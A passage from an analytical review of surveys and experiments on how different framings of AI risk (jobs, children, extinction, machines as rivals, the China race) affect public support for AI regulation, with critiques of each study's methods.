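| "AI is befriending your children." | 300 | 200 | +0.10 |
| "AI could help terrorists build weapons." | 200 | 250 | −0.05 |
| "AI could end humanity." | 100 | 400 | −0.30 |

The ranking is relative, so the scores add up to zero no matter how good the messages are. A negative score means that people tended to prefer the other messages, not that the message put them off regulation.

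In the real test, messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also did well, and those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and extinction as least compelling, and extinction scored lowest. Scores for children varied least from message to message, which suggests that the topic appealed to people regardless of wording. For both jobs and children, a plain warning of the risk worked better than a personal story or a claim that many people agree.

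Responses differed somewhat by age and politics. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, while those aged 25 to 34 were more receptive to the message about inequality. The message about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that extinction performed worst "across all demographics", and *From catastrophic to concrete*, a summary by a co-author's think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, repeats this claim. The detailed results don't support it. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. That ranking is uncertain, because only about 125 respondents were that young if the sample matched the adult population. Still, it is a reason not to rule out the extinction frame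 for a student audience.

### What the ranking leaves open

The main weakness is that each theme's score depends on only three messages. The number of respondents is less of a concern, because they answered nearly 16,000 questions between them and each message appeared about 3,500 times. But one badly chosen message can drag down a whole theme. The mental health theme's average rises to about zero without a message about an AI therapist that left someone doubting what was real. Better messages about extinction might have raised that theme's score, and surveying more people about the same three wouldn't reveal this.

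The test also had no control group, unlike experiments on job-loss warnings and extinction headlines, and it did not measure support for any policy. It therefore can't show that a message about jobs raises support for regulation by even one point, or that a message about extinction doesn't. An experiment that could show this would have needed far more people. Dividing the 1,063 respondents into six message groups and a control group would have put about 150 people in each, enough to reliably detect only shifts of about 16 points or more by the formula given earlier.

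An average score can also mislead a campaign that needs activists more than general approval. If 30% of people pick a message as most compelling and another 30% pick it as least, it scores zero, the same as a message nobody picks either way. But the divisive message might bring far more people to a protest.

None of the six themes was the rival frame, so the test can't show whether it would have done better or worse than messages about jobs. But the focus groups suggest that people don't fully separate losing work to AI from being rivalled by it. Participants often talked about respect and being replaceable. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that fear for jobs is partly about dignity and personal value, since it was common even when US unemployment was only 4.2%. That makes job loss an identity threat as well as a realistic one. Messages about jobs may have scored well partly because they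 made people feel replaceable, as the rival frame also does.

The researchers also had a stake in the subject. The Seismic Foundation aims to raise awareness of AI and encourage public action, and it endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Another co-author works at Blue State, a campaign agency. They have no obvious motive to underrate extinction, because they want rules against catastrophic risks and would benefit from knowing that such warnings work. But Seismic had published its findings on jobs and relationships three months before the message test, and researchers who expect certain themes to win may unintentionally write better messages for them.

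### From worry to action

The focus groups also gave a reason to doubt the top-scoring theme, jobs. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs might therefore lead people to retrain rather than press legislators to act. Children's safety may be better at prompting political action. Trippenbach and colleagues describe it as a concern of both parties, and respondents without children ranked it second among the six themes.

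A better test would give people a chance to act. Social Change Lab, a British research organisation, proposed one in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding request on Manifund. It planned to present different harms to randomly assigned groups, then measure both what people said they would do and actions such as signing a petition.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports the organisation's March 2026 trial of 3,467 British adults. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

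The trial makes the low ranking of extinction more credible, since it was randomised, took place in another country and also ranked extinction last. But it gives less support to the rest of the advice. The top harm was one that Trippenbach and colleagues had not tested. Relationships, the most common worry in the five-country survey, did poorly, so what people worry about evidently doesn't predict well what they will act on. The index also doesn't show how many more people signed the petition after reading about one harm than another, and campaigners would need that number to judge how much the choice of topic matters.

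*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also compares a February 2026 protest in London about extinction risk, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The numbers aren't comparable, because signing a petition takes much less effort than attending a protest. The residents also had a specific local decision they could change, which may explain their success better than the topic does. People who oppose a data centre in their town may also have no opinion about safety testing.

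### From everyday harms to wider rules

Trippenbach and colleagues recognise that people who worry about jobs and children may not ask for the rules that would prevent a catastrophe, but they argue that salience creates "policy demand". When different groups complain about different harms from AI, legislators face pressure from many sides and may pass laws that go beyond any single complaint. In response to suicides linked to chatbots, for example, they might require safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. The same requirements could apply to systems with catastrophic risks, and regulators would already have the staff and experience to enforce them.

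Proponents of this view cite environmental policy as a precedent, where separate concerns about air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into one lasting agenda. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* adds a British case. After Molly Russell died, a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death, and public attention moved from harmful posts to the way companies design their platforms. The Online Safety Act that followed covered far more than the content she had seen.

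These examples show that a narrow harm can lead to broad rules, but not how often, because advocates picked them afterwards from the successes. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the environmental comparison is a heuristic, and warn that a campaign could end with parental controls or content warnings that calm the public without giving regulators new abilities. The campaign could also provoke companies into dismissing the whole subject as a moral panic.

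Everyday harms and alignment risk also require different tests. To find out whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, testers can talk to it as a distressed teenager might. To test for alignment risk, they have to find out whether a system has goals its makers did not intend, including goals it might hide during the test. A law that lets a regulator demand any test it considers necessary would cover both, but a law that lists checks for children's products would probably miss alignment risk.

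Researchers could test the part of this argument that concerns public opinion. They could randomly assign people to read a message about AI and children, a message about AI and jobs, or no message, then ask them a few weeks later to rank AI against other political issues. This would show whether the messages have a lasting effect on the salience of AI. The same people could then take part in a conjoint experiment with proposals ranging from age limits on chatbots to mandatory testing of all powerful models. If the message about children raised support only for age limits, voters would not be showing the wider demand that Trippenbach and colleagues hope for.

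Legislators' responses are harder to test because researchers can't randomly assign scandals to countries. The most useful evidence would be a study of many past campaigns against narrow harms from technology, both successful and failed, that counted how often they led to laws covering more than the original complaint.

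## The view that the choice of message matters little or backfires

Sceptics doubt that campaigners gain much by choosing between these messages. Some think the public already wants rules on AI and will keep wanting them no matter how anyone describes AI. Others think combative messages backfire, either by discouraging people from taking part in politics or by giving opponents of regulation an argument about China.

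### Support across different wordings

Public concern about AI rose sharply in 2023 and then levelled off. In Pew Research Center's surveys (2026), the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's release. It has stayed between 50% and 52% in the three surveys since. Between August 2024 and June 2026, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% to 71%, so people became more pessimistic about work without becoming more concerned overall. The question about concern doesn't measure support for any policy, but the results suggest that three years of warnings have had little effect on the public mood.

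On policy, sceptics can cite the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11. The institute advocates regulation and wrote the questions. It asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Five questions made people choose between oversight and a lighter approach, and three asked whether they supported a single proposal.

| Question | For oversight | Against oversight |
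|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% |
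| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% |

Oversight won every time, by at least five to two. Support is also high in surveys by organisations that don't campaign on AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

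The AI Policy Institute writes that it paired most options with their strongest objection, but the full wording in its *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that it did not do so equally well each time. In the question that produced 78%, the option of no regulation did not mention faster innovation or less red tape. It stated only that users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. The question that produced 59% did include the critics' argument that testing could give government too much influence over private companies and slow American AI development.

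Objections don't explain all the variation, because the question that produced 71% included similar ones. The 12-point difference may reflect a preference about who does the testing, because companies would run the tests in that question and government experts would run them in the 59% question.

The survey is weak evidence that framing doesn't matter, because its eight questions varied the policy, the alternative and the arguments at once, and none compared a description of AI as a rival with a description of it as a tool. The institute mentions split-sample experiments, but the toplines give no separate sample sizes for these eight questions. If the same people answered all eight in a row, some may have repeated their earlier answers to be consistent, which would make support look steadier than it is.

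The survey also found a much larger swing in support for a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's, depending on the alternative offered. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, but when it was mandatory safety standards, only 21% did. Both questions described the ban in nearly the same way. Most people who chose it over no regulation apparently wanted some kind of limit and took the only one available. Which policies a campaigner offers could therefore matter far more than how they describe AI.

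Support also has more room to rise in some groups than among voters overall. Among voters aged 18 to 34, only 50% preferred required review to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters. A ceiling effect is a good reason to expect little from a message about an off switch, which 86% of voters already wanted, but not from a message to young people about required review.

### Belief without priority

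Even a message that changed people's minds might not change politics. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (The Argument, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between May 29 and June 3. In the survey, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, while 6% placed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not place AI in their top two.

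These figures imply that about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI that high. Roughly 7% of those who expected extinction ranked it that high, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes these estimates imprecise, but people who believe AI will probably end humanity seem hardly more likely than others to treat it as a leading issue. If so, a campaign could double the number of people who believe this and barely change the number of voters who care enough to act on it.

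"Don't care" is too strong. A respondent limited to two issues might pick the cost of living and health care even if AI came third. People may also rank an issue low because they see no candidate or bill that would address it. But the result fits the low ranking of AI in the Seismic Foundation's five countries, and it is a problem for both camps of advocates, who assume that a sufficiently worrying message will lead to political pressure.

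### When politicians talk about AI

The main evidence that political messages about AI backfire comes from a preregistered experiment reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026). In October and early November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy to read one of three short speeches by an invented politician, or no speech.

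The optimistic speech predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs, worse conditions and lower wages, with the benefits going to "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech called the future uncertain and promised to do both. People who read a speech had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing.

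Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and gave arguments for their answer. They also chose policies from a list of nine and said whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the speeches. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows each speech's effect relative to the control group, in percentage points.

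| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as an argument | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 (not significant) |

Battiston and colleagues' subtitle is "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", but only the optimistic and balanced speeches reduced it. The pessimistic speech, the most combative of the three, had no detectable effect on willingness to sign. Its true effect probably lies between a fall of about 2 points and a rise of about 3. It increased demand for intervention the most. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against reassuring people than against alarming them.

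The balanced speech mostly reduced willingness to sign the petition for promoting AI, which fell by 3.4 points. That drop does not hurt people who want limits on AI. The optimistic speech did hurt them, because it reduced willingness to sign the petition for protecting workers by 2.3 points.

Only about 3% of participants signed a petition on the website, and the researchers could not tell which speech they had read. Of the 320 who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. A campaigner might reasonably conclude that alarming speeches can be combined with moderate demands.

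The effects varied somewhat by country. The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy and 6.3 in the United States, but by only 2.7 in Germany, which could be chance. The drop in willingness to sign after the other two speeches was statistically clear only in the United States. Among people over 65, the pessimistic speech raised willingness to sign by 6.7 points, the opposite of a backfire. But the researchers examined a dozen subgroups, and with that many comparisons a result of this size can easily occur by chance.

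The results for specific policies are more discouraging for advocates of AI rules. All three speeches slightly raised support, by similar amounts, for constraining large technology companies, a category that combined stronger regulation of AI and social media with breaking up monopolies. Warning people about AI therefore had no clear advantage over praising it. The pessimistic speech made people want politicians to act, but it did little to make them favor particular policies.

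The effects also did not seem to last. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no differences between the groups in demand for intervention or for any specific policy. With around 750 people per group, the formula given earlier implies that the follow-up could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more. It could have missed the pessimistic speech's original 6.7-point effect, but it would probably have detected the original gap of more than 9 points between the optimistic and pessimistic groups if that gap had lasted.

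The experiment did not test framing AI as a rival to humans. The pessimistic speech combined a job-loss frame with resentment of rich technologists, and it did not describe machines as better than people. The experiment also predates two years of rapid progress in AI. It remains unclear whether a politician who called AI a competitor to humanity would attract people or put them off.

### From rival machines to rival nations

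A message can also backfire when opponents reuse it. If campaigners persuade the public that AI will soon outperform humans at almost everything, they also persuade it that whichever country controls such AI will have an enormous advantage. An opponent of regulation can accept all of this and then argue that China is close behind, that rules would let China win by slowing down American companies, and that the rules are therefore more dangerous than the technology.

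Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the conclusion of this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice": the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri, a law professor, identifies three assumptions behind it:

1. A lead gained through deregulation will last.
2. Safety rules slow companies down considerably.
3. Getting ahead improves national security by more than the missing safeguards harm it.

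Abiri rejects all three. He answers the first by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and concludes that it makes no sense to give up safety permanently for a temporary gain in speed.

Politicians and companies use the argument openly. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing on the AI race, he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told President Trump that America had to win "the AI War". It also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese domination the greatest risk of AI in an essay opposing safety regulation.

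Abiri finds a similar pattern in Beijing, although he has to infer motives from public statements and successive drafts of rules. Chinese leaders say the country must seize the high ground in AI. In 2023 the government dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules for generative AI but kept security assessments and strict controls on content.

Most of these speakers did not need to get the idea from safety campaigners, since rivalry with China was already a familiar theme in American politics. The closest case to the feared reversal is the 2023 Senate testimony of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He warned of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security from AI within two to three years, and also argued that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. His testimony shows that the warning and the argument against a pause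 are easy to combine, but not that hearing the warning makes the public more receptive to the argument.

### The race frame and public opinion

Estimates of how many Americans care about the AI race depend on how pollsters measure it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reported that 72% of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. A score of 6 is barely above the midpoint, so this figure includes many people with mild views. When Pew Research Center (2026) used verbal categories in June, only 43% said it was extremely or very important for the country to be the leader. That share was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats, so the national-race frame has a larger natural audience among Republicans.

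At least one experiment has randomly varied the frame. In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of their 2019 survey report, the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe assigned Americans to read one of three short news articles or none. One article argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. Another, quoting Elon Musk, warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning with an appeal to common humanity from Stephen Hawking.

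Only Musk's warning clearly changed opinion, reducing agreement with investing more in military AI by 27%. The article about staying ahead had little effect on what people wanted, which is mildly reassuring for people who fear the national-race frame. But everyone in the experiment, including the control group, had first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, so the experiment measured the effect of an extra article on people already reminded of the race. The questions covered military investment and cooperation with China, which could include common safety standards, but not rules for American companies.

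Rivalry between countries may increase support for some restrictions. In a pilot experiment with 199 Americans, Zhang and Zu, in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, varied where a technology came from and asked whether government should encourage or restrict its use. Support for encouraging advanced technology averaged 3.5 when it came from a domestic firm and 2.6 when it came from a competitor country. The sample was small, and people who want to keep out Chinese chatbots may not want safety tests for American ones.

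Recent polls suggest that most voters want both AI safety and an American lead in AI, but choose safety when they can't have both. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most of 2,702 registered voters in April preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead as a result. More Republicans favoured the rules than opposed them, though by a smaller margin than other voters. In an earlier survey by the same firm, most voters also wanted to maintain America's lead.

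The AI Policy Institute's polling found similar results, with some signs of weaker support. Given the option of helping American companies stay ahead of foreign competitors, 69% still preferred a focus on safety review. Support for shared international safety standards was 55%, and 49% among Republicans, when the question included opponents' warning that China would continue without restrictions. Concern about adversaries also helped support for some rules, with 70% in favor of requiring AI companies to protect their systems from foreign governments.

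None of these polls can show how much mentioning China lowers support, because no comparison group answered the same question without it. The 55% might be low because the question mentioned China or because many Americans distrust international agreements. This evidence therefore doesn't test how the national-race frame affects support for domestic safety rules.

An experiment could test whether framing AI as a rival helps opponents of safety review. Researchers could ask everyone about required safety review and add the objection about China for a random half. If 65% supported review without the objection, detecting a 5-point fall would take about 1,430 people in each half. A third group could first read that AI is overtaking humans. If the objection then reduced support more in this group than among the others, the rival frame would be helping opponents of review. Comparing the two reductions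 would require much larger groups.

### Whether repetition would change the picture

People who favour strong warnings reply that these studies test the wrong thing. They argue that voters come to see AI as a priority over months, as they hear the same warning from friends, newspapers and politicians, and that reading three paragraphs from a stranger in a single survey can't reproduce this. That would explain why the effects of one speech had faded two months later.

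Concern about AI has risen quickly before, by 14 points in less than eight months between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Pew Research Center. People were using ChatGPT for the first time as well as reading about it, so experience may have mattered more than any message. Discussion of The Argument's poll also suggests that experience matters more than repetition. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, compares AI with abortion, where polls gave little sign of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make AI a leading issue.

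Pew's figures are a problem for the reply. Americans heard a great deal about AI between 2023 and 2026, including warnings of extinction and mass unemployment, but the share who were more concerned than excited did not rise. Defenders can point out that Pew asked about concern, which may hold steady while people come to see AI as a higher priority. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, though that is as much a prediction about other people as a statement of their own views.

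The reply may also be impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a failed experiment used too little exposure. They would need to state in advance how much exposure should be enough. A campaign could then run the same advertisements for three months in randomly chosen towns, leave similar towns without them, and ask residents of both to rank AI against other issues before, during and several months after the advertisements run.

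## What happens when people are told that machines outperform them

The simplest way to frame machines as rivals is to claim that they do things better than people. Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, tested the effect of this claim by showing Americans videos of robots. Unlike the polls on superintelligence, their experiment compared people who heard the claim with people who heard only that the machines could do the same tasks. But it measured support for robotics research, not for safety policy.

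### Robots that outperform people

Yogeeswaran and colleagues recruited 331 people online to watch one of four documentary-style videos, each about four minutes long. All four videos showed real robots cleaning, driving and looking after elderly people while a narrator described progress in robotics. The researchers kept the 311 people who finished the study and spent long enough on it to have watched the video.

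Each video also included a one-minute interview with a robot. Some viewers saw Geminoid HI-2, an android with hair, skin and clothes that was made to look like its engineer. Others saw NAO, which has a human shape but is clearly not a person. The videos then claimed either that these new robots could outperform humans at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving, or only that they could do these things. In a pilot study, 85 other people had rated Geminoid as more humanlike than NAO but about equally capable.

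After the video, participants rated how much robots in general threatened human jobs, resources and safety (realistic threat) and human uniqueness (identity threat). They also read about the National Robotics Initiative, a US government research programme, and rated their support for it and for spending taxpayers' money on robotics research. The table shows the average ratings.

| Outcome | Geminoid, can do the tasks | Geminoid, outperforms humans | NAO, can do the tasks | NAO, outperforms humans |
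|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic threat (1–7) | 4.33 | 4.88 | 4.49 | 4.25 |
| Identity threat (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.56 | 3.74 | 3.65 |
| Support for robotics research (1–10) | 5.94 | 5.12 | 5.21 | 5.85 |

Among people who saw Geminoid, the claim that robots outperform humans raised realistic threat by 0.55 points and identity threat by 0.69, and lowered support for research by 0.82. All three changes were statistically significant. Among people who saw NAO, the same claim moved all three averages in the opposite direction, but none of those changes was significant.

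Statisticians call it an interaction when a message's effect depends on something else, such as the robot's appearance. Its size here is the difference between the message's effects with the two robots. The message lowered average research support by 0.82 with Geminoid and raised it by 0.64 with NAO, so the interaction is 1.46 points. For realistic threat, it is 0.79 points. Yogeeswaran and colleagues tested these differences directly and found them significant for all three outcomes. This is stronger evidence of an interaction than a significant effect for one robot and not the other, which could happen even if the message had the same effect with both.

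Telling people that machines outperform them lowered support for research by only about 0.1 points, averaged over the two robots. Yogeeswaran and colleagues had expected the claim to matter on its own, but it made people feel threatened only when the robot also looked human.

The researchers suggest that people see a capable but obviously mechanical robot as a useful device under human control. An android that outperforms people is harder to dismiss because it resembles them in both looks and abilities. This fits Wang and Peng's argument that people compare themselves only with outgroups that are similar enough. The implications for chatbots are less clear, since they have no face but talk like people. Describing chatbots as rivals might have the same effect as it did with Geminoid, or no effect, as with NAO.

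Even if Geminoid also seemed creepier or less friendly than NAO, that alone can't explain the results. When the video made no claim about outperforming humans, people who saw Geminoid felt no more threatened than people who saw NAO, and they supported research slightly more.

Sample size is a bigger problem, since each group had only about 80 people. The true fall in research support among those who saw Geminoid could be from almost nothing to about 1.6 points. A study this small can reliably detect only interactions of at least about 0.6 standard deviations, and the three it found were between 0.5 and 0.6. Since small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, the real ones are probably smaller. I would also want to see the result replicated with other robots, because two machines can't represent all humanlike and machine-like robots.

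Even if the result is right, it doesn't show that the rival frame raises support for safety policy, because cutting a public research programme would leave companies free to build whatever they liked. People who saw robots as a realistic threat, meaning a threat to things like jobs and safety, tended to support the research less (a correlation of −.45), and the link with identity threat was weaker (−.30). This hints that a message about human pride may do less to change policy views than one about jobs and safety, even if it stirs people just as much.

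### Independence and humanlike language

A machine's autonomy may threaten people more than its ability does, as Zhao and colleagues' correlations suggested. Pauketat and colleagues report that in Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck's *Can we control it?* (2017), describing a robot as autonomous raised both realistic and identity threat and increased support for halting robotics research. Halting research is closer to safety policy than cutting its funding is. But in their own experiments with the imaginary assistant Corion, Pauketat and colleagues found that autonomy had no detectable effect on support for bans. The results may differ because robots have bodies, because the policy questions differed, or by chance.

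In Pauketat and colleagues' first experiment, people who read that Corion was autonomous also agreed more that AI systems deserve respect and fair treatment. This effect was 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 0.28 for perceived harm. Describing AI as autonomous can therefore make it seem both more dangerous and more deserving of moral concern, and that concern might make some people reluctant to restrict it.

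Pauketat and colleagues also varied whether Corion was described as having feelings. Describing it that way raised support for bans in an experiment with 256 people, lowered it in one with 741, and made no difference in one with 1,451. The researchers suggest that the release of ChatGPT between the first two experiments may have changed how people reacted. Campaigners can't count on portraying AI as having feelings to build support for limits.

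Most public writing about AI is less dramatic than this and only uses humanlike verbs such as "thinks" and "decides". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether these verbs affect how people see AI. Their US participants read seven or eight pages about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. One version explained that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind the models.

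Before and after reading, participants answered questions such as whether humans might lose control of AI and whether it would match doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of humanlike language on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. This is more informative than a non-significant result, though a small effect could still exist or build up over years of exposure.

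Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, and afterwards they saw its impact on society less positively. Less than an hour of reading could therefore change opinions, but the articles' content seems to have mattered more than their verbs. These readers also became less confident that testing can make AI safe. That change is harder to interpret, because the questions about testing differed before and after the reading, and the analysis did not compare these readers with another group. If the change is real, it could be a problem for people who campaign for mandatory testing, since someone who doubts that tests work might prefer a ban or support neither. The study did not measure support for any policy.

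### The second-species argument in front of the public

The research group that set out the second-species argument also tested it in four informal polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. Respondents estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and gave a new estimate.

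In the main poll, 65% of respondents gave the same estimate after reading an argument, 20% gave a higher one and 15% a lower one. Across all arguments except a control, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The largest increases came from arguments about human activity getting out of hand, for example through catastrophic tools or changes that come too fast, followed by the second-species argument and others about dangerous new agents. An argument from expert opinion did worst, perhaps because it put the experts' estimate at around 5%, lower than many respondents' own.

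This ranking is fragile. With 500 people and eleven arguments, about 45 people read each one. If the overall shares applied to the second-species argument, about nine of its readers raised their estimate and seven lowered it, so a few different answers could have moved it several places. The answer format also mattered, since people changed their estimates much more often with a slider than with a text box, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same number twice.

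The control argument claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It ranked third from last at raising people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe, but third for how compelling people found it. Respondents may have thought it was a good argument about music. Still, the result is a reason for caution about tests that ask people to judge messages, such as the MaxDiff test that ranked extinction last.

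The first, much smaller poll listed counterarguments below each argument. Of its 40 respondents, 21 lowered their estimate and only seven raised it. In the later poll, which left out the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly. The group did not randomly assign people to see counterarguments, so other differences between the polls may have contributed to the different results. But opponents are likely to answer campaigners' arguments, and an argument that has a small effect when unopposed might well fail in a debate.

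### Aversion to AI and support for rules

People can dislike the idea of relying on AI without wanting the government to restrict it. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 400 people online about using AI to diagnose diseases and drive cars. More socially conservative people were less comfortable with both, but the links were weak. After accounting for age, gender, income and education, the standardised coefficients were −.13 for diagnosis and −.19 for driving (in a simple comparison, −1 would be the strongest possible negative link).

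Castelo and Ward attribute the link between conservatism and discomfort with AI to perceived risk rather than threats to human uniqueness. Conservatives saw these uses of AI as riskier, and this statistically accounted for most of their discomfort. Before answering, everyone in this study read that AI can already do many jobs better than humans and might one day develop its own goals. Because nobody answered without reading this message, the study can't show its effect.

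Conservatives' greater discomfort with AI may not lead them to support regulating it. In their seven-country survey, Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear relationship between political ideology and support for AI regulation. Support was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk and among those who knew more about it. Ideology may show no clear relationship because many conservatives distrust both AI and government intervention, and the two attitudes cancel out. If so, presenting AI as a rival might make conservatives less willing to ride in a driverless car without making them more willing to regulate its manufacturer. This is a guess, because the two studies cover different countries and years.

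### Messages about benefits and dangers

Campaigners choosing between frames also need to know how people respond when told that AI will help them. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested the "social progress" and "Pandora's box" frames in an experiment. In March 2020 they surveyed 1,936 American adults, who read one of these frames, both or neither. People given the progress frame read a sentence saying that AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Those given the Pandora's box frame were warned that AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity".

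Support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged 2.59 after the progress frame, 2.41 after the Pandora's box frame and 2.50 with no frame. The two frames differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group, so it is unclear which frame changed opinions. People who read both framing sentences averaged 2.55, close to the control group. Reading both may be the most realistic condition, since most people hear both kinds of message.

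Pictures had no clear effect alone but seemed to strengthen the effect of matching text. Support for AI was lowest, at 2.22, when the Pandora's box frame appeared with pictures of killer machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. It was highest, at 2.70, when the progress frame appeared with pictures of Siri and Amazon's smart speaker. The scale combined support for developing AI, publicly funding AI research and not banning AI. Only the question about a ban concerned a safety policy, and the published averages don't separate it from the others.

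A later American experiment used longer messages and included separate questions about regulation. In May 2024, about 3,000 people each read a roughly 400-word mock news article about AI's benefits, a similar article about its risks, or only a short definition of AI. Both articles covered topics such as jobs, health care, public safety and education. The table shows how each article changed average answers on 7-point scales, compared with the definition alone.

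| Outcome | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Expects AI to have positive effects | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Supports further development of AI | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Considers federal regulation important | No significant effect | +0.21 |

The risks article increased support for regulation, which is some of the better evidence that alarming messages can build support for limits. But it reduced support for developing AI by about three times as much. Measuring only attitudes to AI would therefore have greatly overstated the article's effect on support for regulation. Part of the gap may be a ceiling effect, if most people already considered regulation important. The benefits article made people more favourable to AI without detectably weakening their support for rules.

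These numbers are less certain because the researchers screened the groups differently. They removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. The control group therefore probably kept more inattentive people, who may have answered differently for reasons unrelated to the messages. The risks article also covered many harms at once, so it doesn't show what effect a message about machines outperforming people would have.

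Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found a similar gap between beliefs and policy views. They gave 2,142 Americans a short text about AI's environmental benefits, a text about its environmental costs, or no text. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact and their support for regulation on scales from −100 to 100. The positive text raised belief that AI helps the environment by 20.5 points, and the negative text lowered it by 29.4. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies fell by only 4.2 points after the positive text and rose by 5.4 after the negative one.

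Their abstract lists lower support for regulation among the effects of positive messages, but the 4.2-point fall was not statistically significant. The 5.4-point rise was significant only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which checks only for a change in the predicted direction. This was legitimate because they had registered their predictions in advance, but the result would narrowly miss significance on the usual two-sided test. The negative text moved support for regulation by about 3% of the scale's range, close to the effect of the risks article in the 2024 experiment.

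The positive text had a much clearer effect on a different policy, raising support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling systems by 15.4 points. Brodeur and colleagues point out that this text was about energy efficiency in buildings, which the subsidy would pay for. People may change their policy views more when a message describes a problem that the policy would solve. If a message presents AI as a rival but never mentions testing or pauses, readers have to work out for themselves how those policies would address the problem.

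### Rivals and tools

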